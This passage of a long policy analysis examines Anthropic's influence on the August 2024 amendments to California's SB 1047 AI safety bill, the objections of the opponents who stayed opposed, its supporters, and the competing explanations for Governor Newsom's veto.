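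The $10 million fine-tuning floor is nearly as strong a case of Anthropic's influence. The July text had no cost floor for fine-tuning, and Anthropic proposed one of $10 million. But others had also pressed for some protection, and the sponsors presented the floor as a concession to open source, so Anthropic probably supplied the number but wasn't the only reason for the change. The requirement to publish redacted protocols also closely follows Anthropic's proposal, but the legislature had to send the documents somewhere once the Division was gone, so Anthropic's request may not fully explain that change.

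The bill would have made developers and cloud operators publish a uniform price schedule. At the June hearing Wiener was still defending price transparency as a way to help start-ups get computing power. In July Anthropic warned of "unintended consequences" for the market, and in August the sponsors used the same phrase to explain why they had dropped the rule. They attributed the complaint to "startups and larger companies", so Anthropic was probably one of several companies that objected.

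Enforcement was already under negotiation when Anthropic wrote. Five weeks earlier, on 18 June, Wiener had promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would restructure it. But that promise does not fully explain the August changes to enforcement, because the new scheme of 3 July still allowed large fines before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic was objecting to that scheme.

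The idea of a harm condition was older than the letter, however. The June version allowed injunctions, damages and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but it allowed fines without either. Wiener also told the June hearing that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had not done the safety evaluation. This misdescribed his bill but was close to the deterrence model that Anthropic proposed in July, so he may not have needed much persuading to restrict fines in August.

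Anthropic therefore probably helped to get the harm condition applied to fines, but it cannot have been behind the removal of the same condition from injunctions, because that went against its wishes.

Anthropic was also not alone in opposing the Frontier Model Division. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin doubted that the state could hire people with the necessary expertise and suggested a shorter list of functions. Wiener replied that he imagined there would be "further changes" to the Division. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the Division's new power over the threshold. Anthropic went further, asking for the Division to be abolished and for the Government Operations Agency to adjust the threshold. The choice of agency proves little, because the Division was already part of it.

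Other changes matched Anthropic's demands, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic caused them. The Chamber had made its catch-22 complaint months before Anthropic's letter, and other opponents had also attacked the perjury penalty, so Wiener might have addressed both issues without hearing from Anthropic.

The June promises also help explain one of the refusals. Wiener had agreed to expand whistleblower protections in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee that obtained the promise, also sat on the Judiciary Committee. Wiener would have had to break a commitment to a colleague whose help he had needed to pass the bill in order to give Anthropic the narrower whistleblower rules it wanted.

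### Complaints about Anthropic's role

People who wanted strong regulation could complain, with some justification, that Anthropic had used its reputation for taking AI risk seriously to weaken a safety bill. Zeff wrote that the amended bill gave the state less power over AI labs, and an objection from Anthropic was harder to dismiss than one from a trade association because Anthropic agreed that the danger was real.

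The whistleblower demand is the hardest part of the letter to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic's proposal would have protected only employees who reported false statements about the protocol or failures to follow it. But the company writes the protocol, so a weak one would leave employees with little to report. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous even though the company had followed its protocol would have had no protection under Anthropic's version of the bill, whereas the enrolled text covered that engineer. Anthropic said it did not want to limit the protections in existing labour law, but it feared that broad rules would encourage "spurious" reports that leaked trade secrets. That fear is a better reason for rules on how employees handle confidential information than for leaving warnings about danger unprotected.

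One could instead complain that a leading company was writing the rules for its own industry. The protocols in SB 1047 resembled a policy Anthropic already had, and the comparison between developers would have favoured a company that had started early. Anthropic would also have benefited directly from a longer reporting deadline and from a rule barring courts from ordering it to delete its models.

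This complaint applies better to the smaller demands than to the main proposal. Sharing liability for other people's misuse could have cost Anthropic a great deal, and so could enforcement against false statements. The rules would not have kept small competitors out of the market, because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million. Large companies without a serious plan would have had the most catching up to do. If such plans are worth having, making those companies write one is a benefit of the law, even if it also helps Anthropic.

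Anthropic's first stated reason was that nobody knew much about preventing catastrophes. It compared safety protocols to "wet clay" and warned that detailed requirements could lock the industry into poor practices. In August Amodei added the political argument that people still disagreed widely about catastrophic risk and that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent it. He thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underrated this problem "until very late in the process".

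On Anthropic's timetable, serious misuse could come before detailed rules did. Amodei thought such misuse might be possible in one to three years, and that detailed rules might start to make sense in two to three, once companies had worked out which practices were best. He acknowledged the dilemma and hoped that audits, liability and requirements to have *some* safety process would cover the gap.

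### What the exchange narrowed

Wiener, the sponsors and Anthropic already agreed that catastrophe was a realistic prospect, that companies would not do enough about it on their own, and that the law should focus on the largest developers. There was also little disagreement about the definition of critical harm. At the June hearing, Bauer-Kahan said nobody had told her directly that they objected to it. Anthropic objected five weeks later, but only to the catch-all clause and the lack of a military exclusion, not to the main categories or the $500 million figure.

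Anthropic and Wiener negotiated over who should decide which precautions were good enough, and whether the state should be able to punish a company before anything had gone wrong. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division and most of the fines that could be imposed before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had withheld its support, came to think the bill was probably worth having.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about how far to trust officials. Anthropic worried that a future Attorney General or agency might use its powers too aggressively, and better evidence about AI would not have settled that. The compromise also offered much less to people who thought catastrophe was remote, because it changed how the state would enforce the duty to guard against catastrophe but kept the duty itself, which they would still have opposed.

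## Opponents who stayed opposed after the August amendments

Anthropic had told the legislature which changes would win it over. Most other opponents had not, so the best way to tell whether the August amendments answered them is to compare what they said before and after 15 August. Their objections fall into three groups:

- **drafting and burden:** the wording is flawed or the duties cost too much;
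- **jurisdiction:** Congress should regulate frontier AI, and California should not;
- **premise:** the risk is speculative, or the evidence is too thin to legislate on.

Amendments could meet objections to how SB 1047 was drafted, but they could not satisfy anyone who wanted Congress to act instead of California, or who thought the danger too speculative for any law.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

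OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill on 21 August, six days after he announced the amendments. Fortune (2024) called the company the latest AI developer to voice opposition. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. It said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It also argued that if states competed for the few qualified people, every agency would end up with less expertise. OpenAI thought states should deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

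Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and had acknowledged that developers could implement it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was mostly right about the first point. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models only as examples of work that belonged in Washington. However, it never wrote that developers could implement the bill.

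The argument about scarce experts was weaker by then, because the legislature had just cut the proposed office that would have hired most of them. But a company could take the danger seriously and still argue that regulation should be federal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended a licensing system to the US Senate in 2023 that would have been much stricter than SB 1047. Preferring a federal law also put no burden on OpenAI as long as Congress failed to pass one.

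Meta had objected to the bill's drafting much earlier. Its deputy chief privacy officer had complained about the burden on open-source developers and about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", the Washington Examiner reported. A week before the amendments, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company was "aligned" with Wiener's goals but called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". He seems to have doubted that any set of marked-up changes would be enough.

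Meta declined to discuss the amendments when they came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched with more than 50 other members, favoured a veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* still listed Meta among the bill's opponents.

The Markup (2024) reported that Google had also sent lawmakers a long letter before the amendments. After the veto, Google thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with him and the federal government on "appropriate safeguards". Neither action shows which objection mattered most to Google.

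### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Complaints from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) are a better test of the August amendments. Its chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter on 2 August, so readers can compare the firm's complaints with the amended bill.

a16z (2024) objected that the perjury penalty would force officers to swear to imprecise predictions, such as the size of the harm a model might cause. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, and the certificates would then tell the state very little. The firm also attacked the Frontier Model Division's power over the thresholds, the lack of a cost floor for fine-tuning, and the vagueness of "reasonable assurance".

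a16z had read the bill more carefully than its author, Wiener, on two points. Wiener wrote in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), dated 1 July, that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The firm replied that the bill created new liability well beyond this, and the text did allow fines before any harm. The firm also noticed that the shutdown duty excluded derivatives outside the developer's control but did not expressly exclude the covered model itself. The August amendments restricted the fines and corrected the shutdown definition.

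SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The firm warned that at least three existing models exceeded this threshold, but they had used that much computing power in their original training, and the bill would not have applied to any of them.

No amendment could easily have met a16z's constitutional objection. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state law is invalid if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. The firm thought the burdens of SB 1047 were "tremendous" and the benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction. This argument depends on a belief about risk, because a judge who thought the bill might prevent a mass-casualty attack would have seen a large benefit to weigh against the burdens.

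Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, had claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that he defended the bill at Y Combinator's headquarters in late July, and that the company's chief executive, Garry Tan, said afterwards that he had not changed his mind. The bill still contained the perjury penalty then, so Tan's remark doesn't show whether he opposed the August version.

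Wiener also complained on 1 July that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, although Y Combinator had been among the first organisations he consulted in 2023. a16z's August letter listed faults at length but offered no replacement wording.

### The chambers of commerce

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for members of the Assembly before their vote, admitted that the August amendments had "touched on" perjury and the timing of training, but still called the bill "broken at its core". In a letter to Newsom on 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organisations, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, repeated that there was "no fixing this bill" and said the threats "in no way appear to be imminent".

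Some of the coalition's remaining drafting objections did not match the amended text. The coalition wrote that developers would be liable for any harm from a model built on theirs, but the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer broke a duty. It also complained that critical harm included "automated phishing campaigns", though such a campaign could have qualified only if it contributed to a catastrophe on the scale the bill required.

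The complaint about customer checks was accurate, and the legislature had not met it. The coalition also reasonably argued that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger, because a cheap, efficient model might cause critical harm yet fall outside the bill. But that argument fits poorly with the coalition's claim that the threats were not imminent.

The coalition wanted federal rules, but it told Newsom it would support "something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards. It was therefore less firmly opposed to state regulation than OpenAI was.

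On 22 August, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill. Its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature", said they would duplicate federal efforts, and warned that open-source developers might find them impossible to meet. The letter objected to the bill "as drafted" but did not discuss the amendments. It cited statements by members of Congress from 7 and 13 August, before the bill was amended.

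### Academics

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had opposed the bill in an op-ed and on stage at the university. After the amendments, the institute's deputy director, Russell Wald, told the Los Angeles Times that he still opposed it. He thought the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Wald was speaking for himself, and Li may have viewed the amended bill differently.

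After the bill passed the Assembly, Andrew Ng, another Stanford professor, criticised it in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Ng thought it made a "fundamental mistake" by regulating the technology instead of its harmful applications. He also expected the bill to lead to fewer open models, making it harder for researchers to find problems in advanced AI.

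### Members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren had asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Her letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. She thought the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also objected to "kill switches", arguing that no entrepreneur would want to build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

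Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) followed four days later. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. He wrote that the legislature was addressing deepfakes and discrimination in other bills because California usually considers such proposals one at a time. About 30 AI bills were still pending. He also told her she had described the shutdown duty inaccurately.

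On 15 August, before the committee amended the bill, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Khanna had said shortly before that legislation was necessary but that the bill "as currently written" would be ineffective, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Of the eight, only Lofgren and Eshoo signed the 19 August letter to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, which took account of the amendments.

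Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the amendments' new public reporting requirements for allowing more insight into AI systems and "their true risks". They would also have supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, though they noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear. They did not repeat the complaint about kill switches, but they may not have dropped it, because they referred Rivas to their previous letter for much of their argument.

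Their first remaining objection was that tests and benchmarks were too undeveloped to justify such a restrictive law. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that researchers still disagreed about its scope and basic definitions. They preferred to target misuse already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography.

Yet making companies test their models and publish their safety plans would produce some of the missing evidence. Lofgren and Eshoo came close to conceding this when they praised the reporting requirements.

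They also thought the bill would barely reduce the danger from weapons. Federal rules could control the physical tools needed to make them, but California could not stop someone from publishing a model in another state for anyone to download. Wiener had already explained, however, that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. It would not cover developers with no business in the state. Controls on physical tools would do nothing about cyberattacks, another of the main dangers the bill addressed.

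Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy laws, against federal override. They made an exception for AI because it affected the whole country and because the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules. They concluded that the bill, "even as amended, would be adverse to the national interest".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the House members in *Setting the Record Straight* that they could override any state law by passing a federal one, and that they should "redirect" their energy to doing so. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them to lead on the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). In June 2026 Congress was still debating a proposal to block certain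 state AI laws for three years.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned" but "ill-informed" after the amendments and again after it passed the Assembly. In her interview with KQED, she did not name a clause she wanted to change. Politico had suggested that she opposed Wiener's bill because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this.

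### Which objections the legislature met

The table sorts the main objections and compares them with the enrolled bill. The demand to regulate uses of AI rather than models is hard to classify, because someone can make it and still believe the risk is real. It is listed under "premise" because it rejects the bill's basic design, and changing that would have required a new bill.

| Kind | Objection | Raised by | Met? |
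|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Perjury penalty | a16z, California Chamber of Commerce, Y Combinator | Yes |
| Drafting | No cost floor for fine-tuning | a16z | Yes |
| Drafting | Shutdown of copies outside the developer's control | a16z | Yes |
| Drafting | The Division's power over thresholds | a16z | Partly: another agency gets it, with cost floors |
| Drafting | Vague standard of safety | a16z, California Chamber of Commerce | Partly: "reasonable care" has more case law |
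| Drafting | Responsibility for other people's modifications | Lofgren, Meta, California Chamber of Commerce | Partly |
| Drafting | Customer checks by cloud operators | California Chamber of Commerce | No |
| Drafting | Thresholds ignore what a model can do | California Chamber of Commerce | No |
| Jurisdiction | The federal government should regulate frontier AI | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No |
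| Jurisdiction | Burden on trade between states | a16z | No |
| Premise | Too little evidence for such a law | Lofgren and Eshoo | No |
| Premise | Threats are not imminent | California Chamber of Commerce | No |
| Premise | Regulate harmful uses, not models | a16z, Ng, California Chamber of Commerce | No |

### Were the drafting objections the real ones?

None of these opponents began to support the bill after the legislature met one of their drafting objections. a16z got most of the changes its letter implied but still did not support SB 1047. The California Chamber acknowledged two improvements but still asked for a veto. Lofgren welcomed Newsom's veto, saying that AI rules should rest on "empirical data" and that the issue belonged at the federal level, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She did not mention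 open-source models or kill switches.

Some opponents had also stayed opposed after earlier amendments. In its coalition letter, the R Street Institute had put the limited duty exemption first among its concerns. The legislature removed the exemption in June, but in August R Street still joined other groups in asking for a veto. After Wiener added the $100 million floor, Anjney Midha of a16z said that the bill had "the same fundamental flaws" because it still regulated models instead of their malicious uses.

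This pattern suggests that the bill's wording did not decide most opponents' positions. It does not prove that their complaints about the wording were insincere, because they had other objections that the legislature never met. Opponents also had little reason to compromise in late August, because the Assembly voted 13 days after Wiener announced the amendments and they could still hope for a veto that would give them everything they wanted.

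Continued opposition from open-source groups is particularly weak evidence of a hidden motive. Mozilla seemed open to negotiation when it wrote on 8 August that the bill had "significant room to be improved", but its main worry was the original developer's responsibility for what others did with open models. The August amendments reduced that responsibility without removing it. The same reason may explain Wald's complaint about academics and open source.

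Anthropic was the only prominent company that clearly changed its position, and it had never rejected the idea of a state law. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported its cautious new position.

Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. A legislator who had doubts about a new office or a perjury penalty could vote for the amended bill even if every trade association still opposed it.

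### The bill's supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern deep learning, already supported SB 1047 before the August amendments. Wiener cited their support in his 1 July letter to the investors, and Gandhi still counted both as supporters after the amendments. Gandhi, a sponsor of the bill, also cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters backed it, but support in such polls depends heavily on how the question describes a bill that few voters have read.

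Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, announced his support on 26 August, 11 days after the amendments. He called it "a tough call" and wrote that California should "probably" pass the bill. He did not mention the amendments, though the timing would fit their having changed his mind. He said that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, which would have been a reason to support the July version too. Wiener also described the endorsement as consistent with Musk's long-standing views.

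William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's letter opposing the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*. The legislature had already weakened the bill by then, so they evidently still supported it after the August concessions.

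## Newsom's veto and the explanations offered for it

After the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August, SB 1047 needed only Newsom's signature. He vetoed it on 29 September. In mid-September he had feared that the bill would discourage people from developing AI, which is hard to reconcile with the objection in his veto message that it covered too few models.

### Newsom at Dreamforce

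Newsom first explained his thinking in public on 17 September at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce. He spoke on stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and a close friend. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made this difficult because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

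Newsom also said he had to consider demonstrable risks versus hypothetical ones, and later said, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" In the reported remarks, he did not say which risks he thought were hypothetical. Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation* reported that he signed several bills against election misinformation on the same stage, and TechCrunch guessed that these addressed demonstrable risks. He called some other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical" than SB 1047, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024).

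Newsom spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters shared. He also hinted that people had exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more worried that California would lose its lead if he signed the "wrong bills over the course of a few years".

*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that two leading figures in AI had argued backstage in front of Newsom about whether he should sign. Newsom said that with a bill like this, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may only have meant that both sides were persuasive. Bettors took his remarks that day as a bad sign: Mowshowitz noted that the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%.

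### The veto message, claim by claim

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He wrote that the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power needed to develop a model, or on "the system's actual risks". The bill did ignore the risks of cheaper models. For models above the $100 million threshold, though, a developer's duties depended on risk, and a harmless model would have needed few safeguards.

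Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because people might assume the state had dealt with all of AI's risks. Narrow laws can have this effect, but the usual remedy is to pass a second law. The veto left developers of both large and small models with no state law requiring them to write a safety plan.

Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and some evidence supported this. On the podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), with the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, released that month. These models improved by using more computing power to "think" before each answer, without a larger training run. Ball said they were the most capable models on the market according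 to benchmarks, yet they appeared to fall outside the bill.

The AI researcher Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Newsom's point prescient because of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. But distillation requires a capable larger model. If that model was large enough for the bill to cover, its developer's tests could have provided the first warning.

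Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical", and the final bill did lack adaptability on small models. In June, Wiener had dropped the clause covering models with equivalent performance, and no agency could lower the minimum training cost at which the bill applied to a model.

In the same sentence as his warning about small models, Newsom mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He presumably meant that the rules for large models would curtail innovation, since dangerous small models would not. He was therefore complaining both that the bill regulated too little and that it regulated too much.

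Newsom next objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This was true, but whether it was a fault depends on the kind of harm. Regulating AI in power grids makes sense if the danger is that a system running one makes a mistake. But when someone uses a general chatbot to plan a biological attack, there may be no high-risk environment for the state to regulate. Mowshowitz argued that rules about uses cannot stop such a person, especially once the model's weights are public.

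Newsom also wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is misleading, because the developer's duties fell on the company that built the model, whatever its customers did with it. A shop that used a covered model to answer shoppers' questions would have had no duties as a developer.

Finally, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define "trajectory analysis", which seems to mean a study of how quickly AI systems are improving and what they are likely to be able to do next. Axios reported that he assigned this analysis to the expert group he announced with the veto. Andrew Ng, who had opposed the bill, welcomed the demand in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and contrasted the bill with the federal government's "evidence-based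 approaches".

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd". Leading AI researchers supported him, but their support was not a forecast of when models would become dangerous. The bill itself would have supplied some of the missing evidence, though, and this also applies to Lofgren and Eshoo's similar complaint.

### What Newsom accepted, and what he left out

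Newsom rejected several of the opponents' main arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, that the state should have "proactive guardrails", and that bad actors should face severe, "clear and enforceable" consequences.

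OpenAI and two House Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, had argued that regulating frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Newsom answered that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. His stated position was closer to Wiener's than to that of most of the people who had asked him for a veto.

Newsom gave Wiener no credit for the August amendments. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty, or the fines for violations that had harmed nobody, all of which Wiener had given up. His demand for proactive guardrails and enforceable consequences fits the July text, which allowed those fines, better than the text he vetoed.

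The omission makes some sense because most of the August concessions changed what developers of covered models had to do and how the state could punish them, while Newsom's main complaint was about which models the bill covered. The amendments to the bill's coverage had only narrowed it. Wiener had spent the summer assuring start-ups that the bill did not apply to small models, and Newsom gave that exclusion as a reason for the veto.

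Newsom also left out the open-source community, although he had singled it out at Dreamforce twelve days earlier.

### Doubt about catastrophic risk

One explanation is that Newsom did not really believe in the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. His wording gives this some support. At Dreamforce he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and in the veto message he wrote of "actual threats" and signing bills on "specific, known risks". Mowshowitz thought Newsom did not "seem to buy existential risk arguments", meaning arguments that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

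But SB 1047 also covered much smaller disasters, including some cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Newsom listed "threats to critical infrastructure" among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" of AI, and state agencies were already studying those threats under his September 2023 executive order. He is more likely to have doubted the danger from engineered pandemics or from AI systems acting on their own.

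Newsom's statement that there was a problem to solve does not settle the matter, because people can hold that belief to different degrees. A governor who thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely can sincerely say that the state should not wait for one and still refuse to accept much economic risk to prevent it.

Ball said on the Lawfare podcast that the dispute was partly about "the capabilities trajectory" of AI and how likely people thought the different outcomes were. The "trajectory analysis" that Newsom asked for would address this question. Ball added that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic knew far more about it than outsiders. He opposed SB 1047 but thought its ideas on audits and whistleblowers might be worth passing separately, partly to better inform public debate.

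### Disagreement over design

Taken at face value, the veto message means that Newsom wanted a law on catastrophic risk but thought this one was badly designed. Many readers did not believe him. Mowshowitz wrote that he did "not buy for a second" that Newsom had found the bill not comprehensive enough. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered smaller models, and pointed out that Newsom had recently worried about SB 1047's chilling effect.

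In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether anyone in California believed that Newsom really vetoed the bill because it covered only the most expensive models. She thought there were reasonable arguments against SB 1047, but that this was not one of them, because start-ups benefit from that limit. She expected that Newsom would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too, and she blamed lobbyists for the veto.

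Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, praised the veto within an hour. She thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big technology companies, dominate AI. If Newsom really wanted to regulate smaller models, her praise contradicted his policy.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that the constituency for rejecting the bill because it did too little about small models was "zero". That slightly overstates the case, since the California Chamber of Commerce and the Assembly privacy committee had both doubted that the bill's thresholds were a good guide to danger. But the Chamber wanted fewer burdens on developers, and the committee passed the bill.

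The design explanation is more believable as an objection to regulating AI models instead of their uses. A contributor to the forum discussion *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* argued that "it's too weak" was not Newsom's actual reason, and that he also objected to treating models differently by size while ignoring where people deployed them. One of Alexander's sources thought Newsom wanted to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. This would fit his preference for "surgical" bills, and Ng and other opponents had argued for the same approach.

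Ball took Newsom's promise to regulate more seriously than most commentators did. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he pointed out that Newsom had, by his own count, signed 17 other AI bills that session and had stated clearly that California might become the country's main AI regulator. Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". But on the podcast he called the veto message "very confusing" and said it contained many contradictions, while Rozenshtein said he could not work out what it meant.

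Wiener objected partly to the timing of Newsom's criticism, which he summarised in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office "when there was time to make changes".

Newsom's handling of another bill strengthens this complaint. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he released a veto message on a bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks. In it he said the legislature had not accepted several amendments he had offered. He could have made a similar offer on SB 1047 if he had wanted it to cover smaller models or particular uses. He may have preferred to stay out of a fight that divided his own party, or he may have settled on his objections only in September. Neither explanation suggests that the bill's design had troubled him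 for long.

### Concern for industry, and the lobbying

Newsom's worry about the AI industry is the best-documented explanation, because he stated it himself before the veto. It also fits his long ties to technology companies, which the Los Angeles Times traced back to his years as a San Francisco supervisor and mayor. He had also vetoed an earlier version of the self-driving truck bill in 2023.

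Newsom also had a fiscal reason to protect the industry. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so booms and slumps in technology can swing its budget between a large surplus and a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that faced so much organised opposition from the industry behind the largest swings in that revenue (Jeremy White and Lara Korte, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024).

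Companies and investors also pressed Newsom directly. White and Korte name Marc Andreessen of a16z, Garry Tan of Y Combinator and the investor Ron Conway among the bill's influential opponents, and report that some of the opponents' lobbyists had ties to Newsom. a16z hired Jason Kinney, whom Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* calls a Newsom confidant. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener. According to Alexander, Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a 2021 recall attempt.

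The official spending figures give limited information about lobbying on SB 1047. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but that total covered dozens of other policies as well. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reports that Google spent $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly total in the state.

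Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news outlets. CalMatters (2024) found that Google's disclosure for the quarter listed the governor's office and more than 30 bills but did not break down the spending. The filings therefore don't show how much of the money was spent on SB 1047, or on lobbying Newsom about it.

Supporters also lobbied Newsom. More than 4,000 people called his office in September to ask him to sign the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, and well-known actors and directors signed a letter supporting the bill. But the callers had less to offer Newsom than his campaign donors did.

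Piper's claim that Newsom was in the lobbyists' pocket is hard to reconcile with some of the bills he signed that year. He approved limits on "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of trade groups representing Meta and Google, and he signed a law requiring AI developers to publish information about their training data. His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, told Politico that Newsom rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of his relationship with the industry.

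Mowshowitz found no major movement in share prices on the day of the Dreamforce remarks or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected SB 1047 to slow AI development badly, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, should have gained from its defeat. This is useful evidence against the direst predictions of harm to the industry, though investors may already have expected a veto, and share prices are a poor guide to the effects on start-ups or academic researchers. Newsom himself had played down the immediate damage.

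Lobbying and sincere concern are difficult to tell apart as explanations for the veto. Newsom would have made the same decision if investors had convinced him that the bill was harmful or if he had merely wanted to keep their support. In either case, he would also have had a reason to stress small models in the veto message, since that objection made the veto look less like a favour to large companies.

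### Political ambition

Many commentators assumed that Newsom was thinking about running for president. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run in the next four to eight years. In *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson called Newsom's stated explanation "disingenuous" and wrote that many observers had expected him to do whatever served his ambitions or satisfied his strongest lobbyists.

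These are inferences from Newsom's incentives, and none of these commentators cites anything he or his advisers said about a campaign. Newsom also had an incentive to sign the bill, because signing would have pleased more voters. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 62% of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it. The institute favours AI regulation, but Ball, an opponent of the bill, had helped to write the question neutrally.

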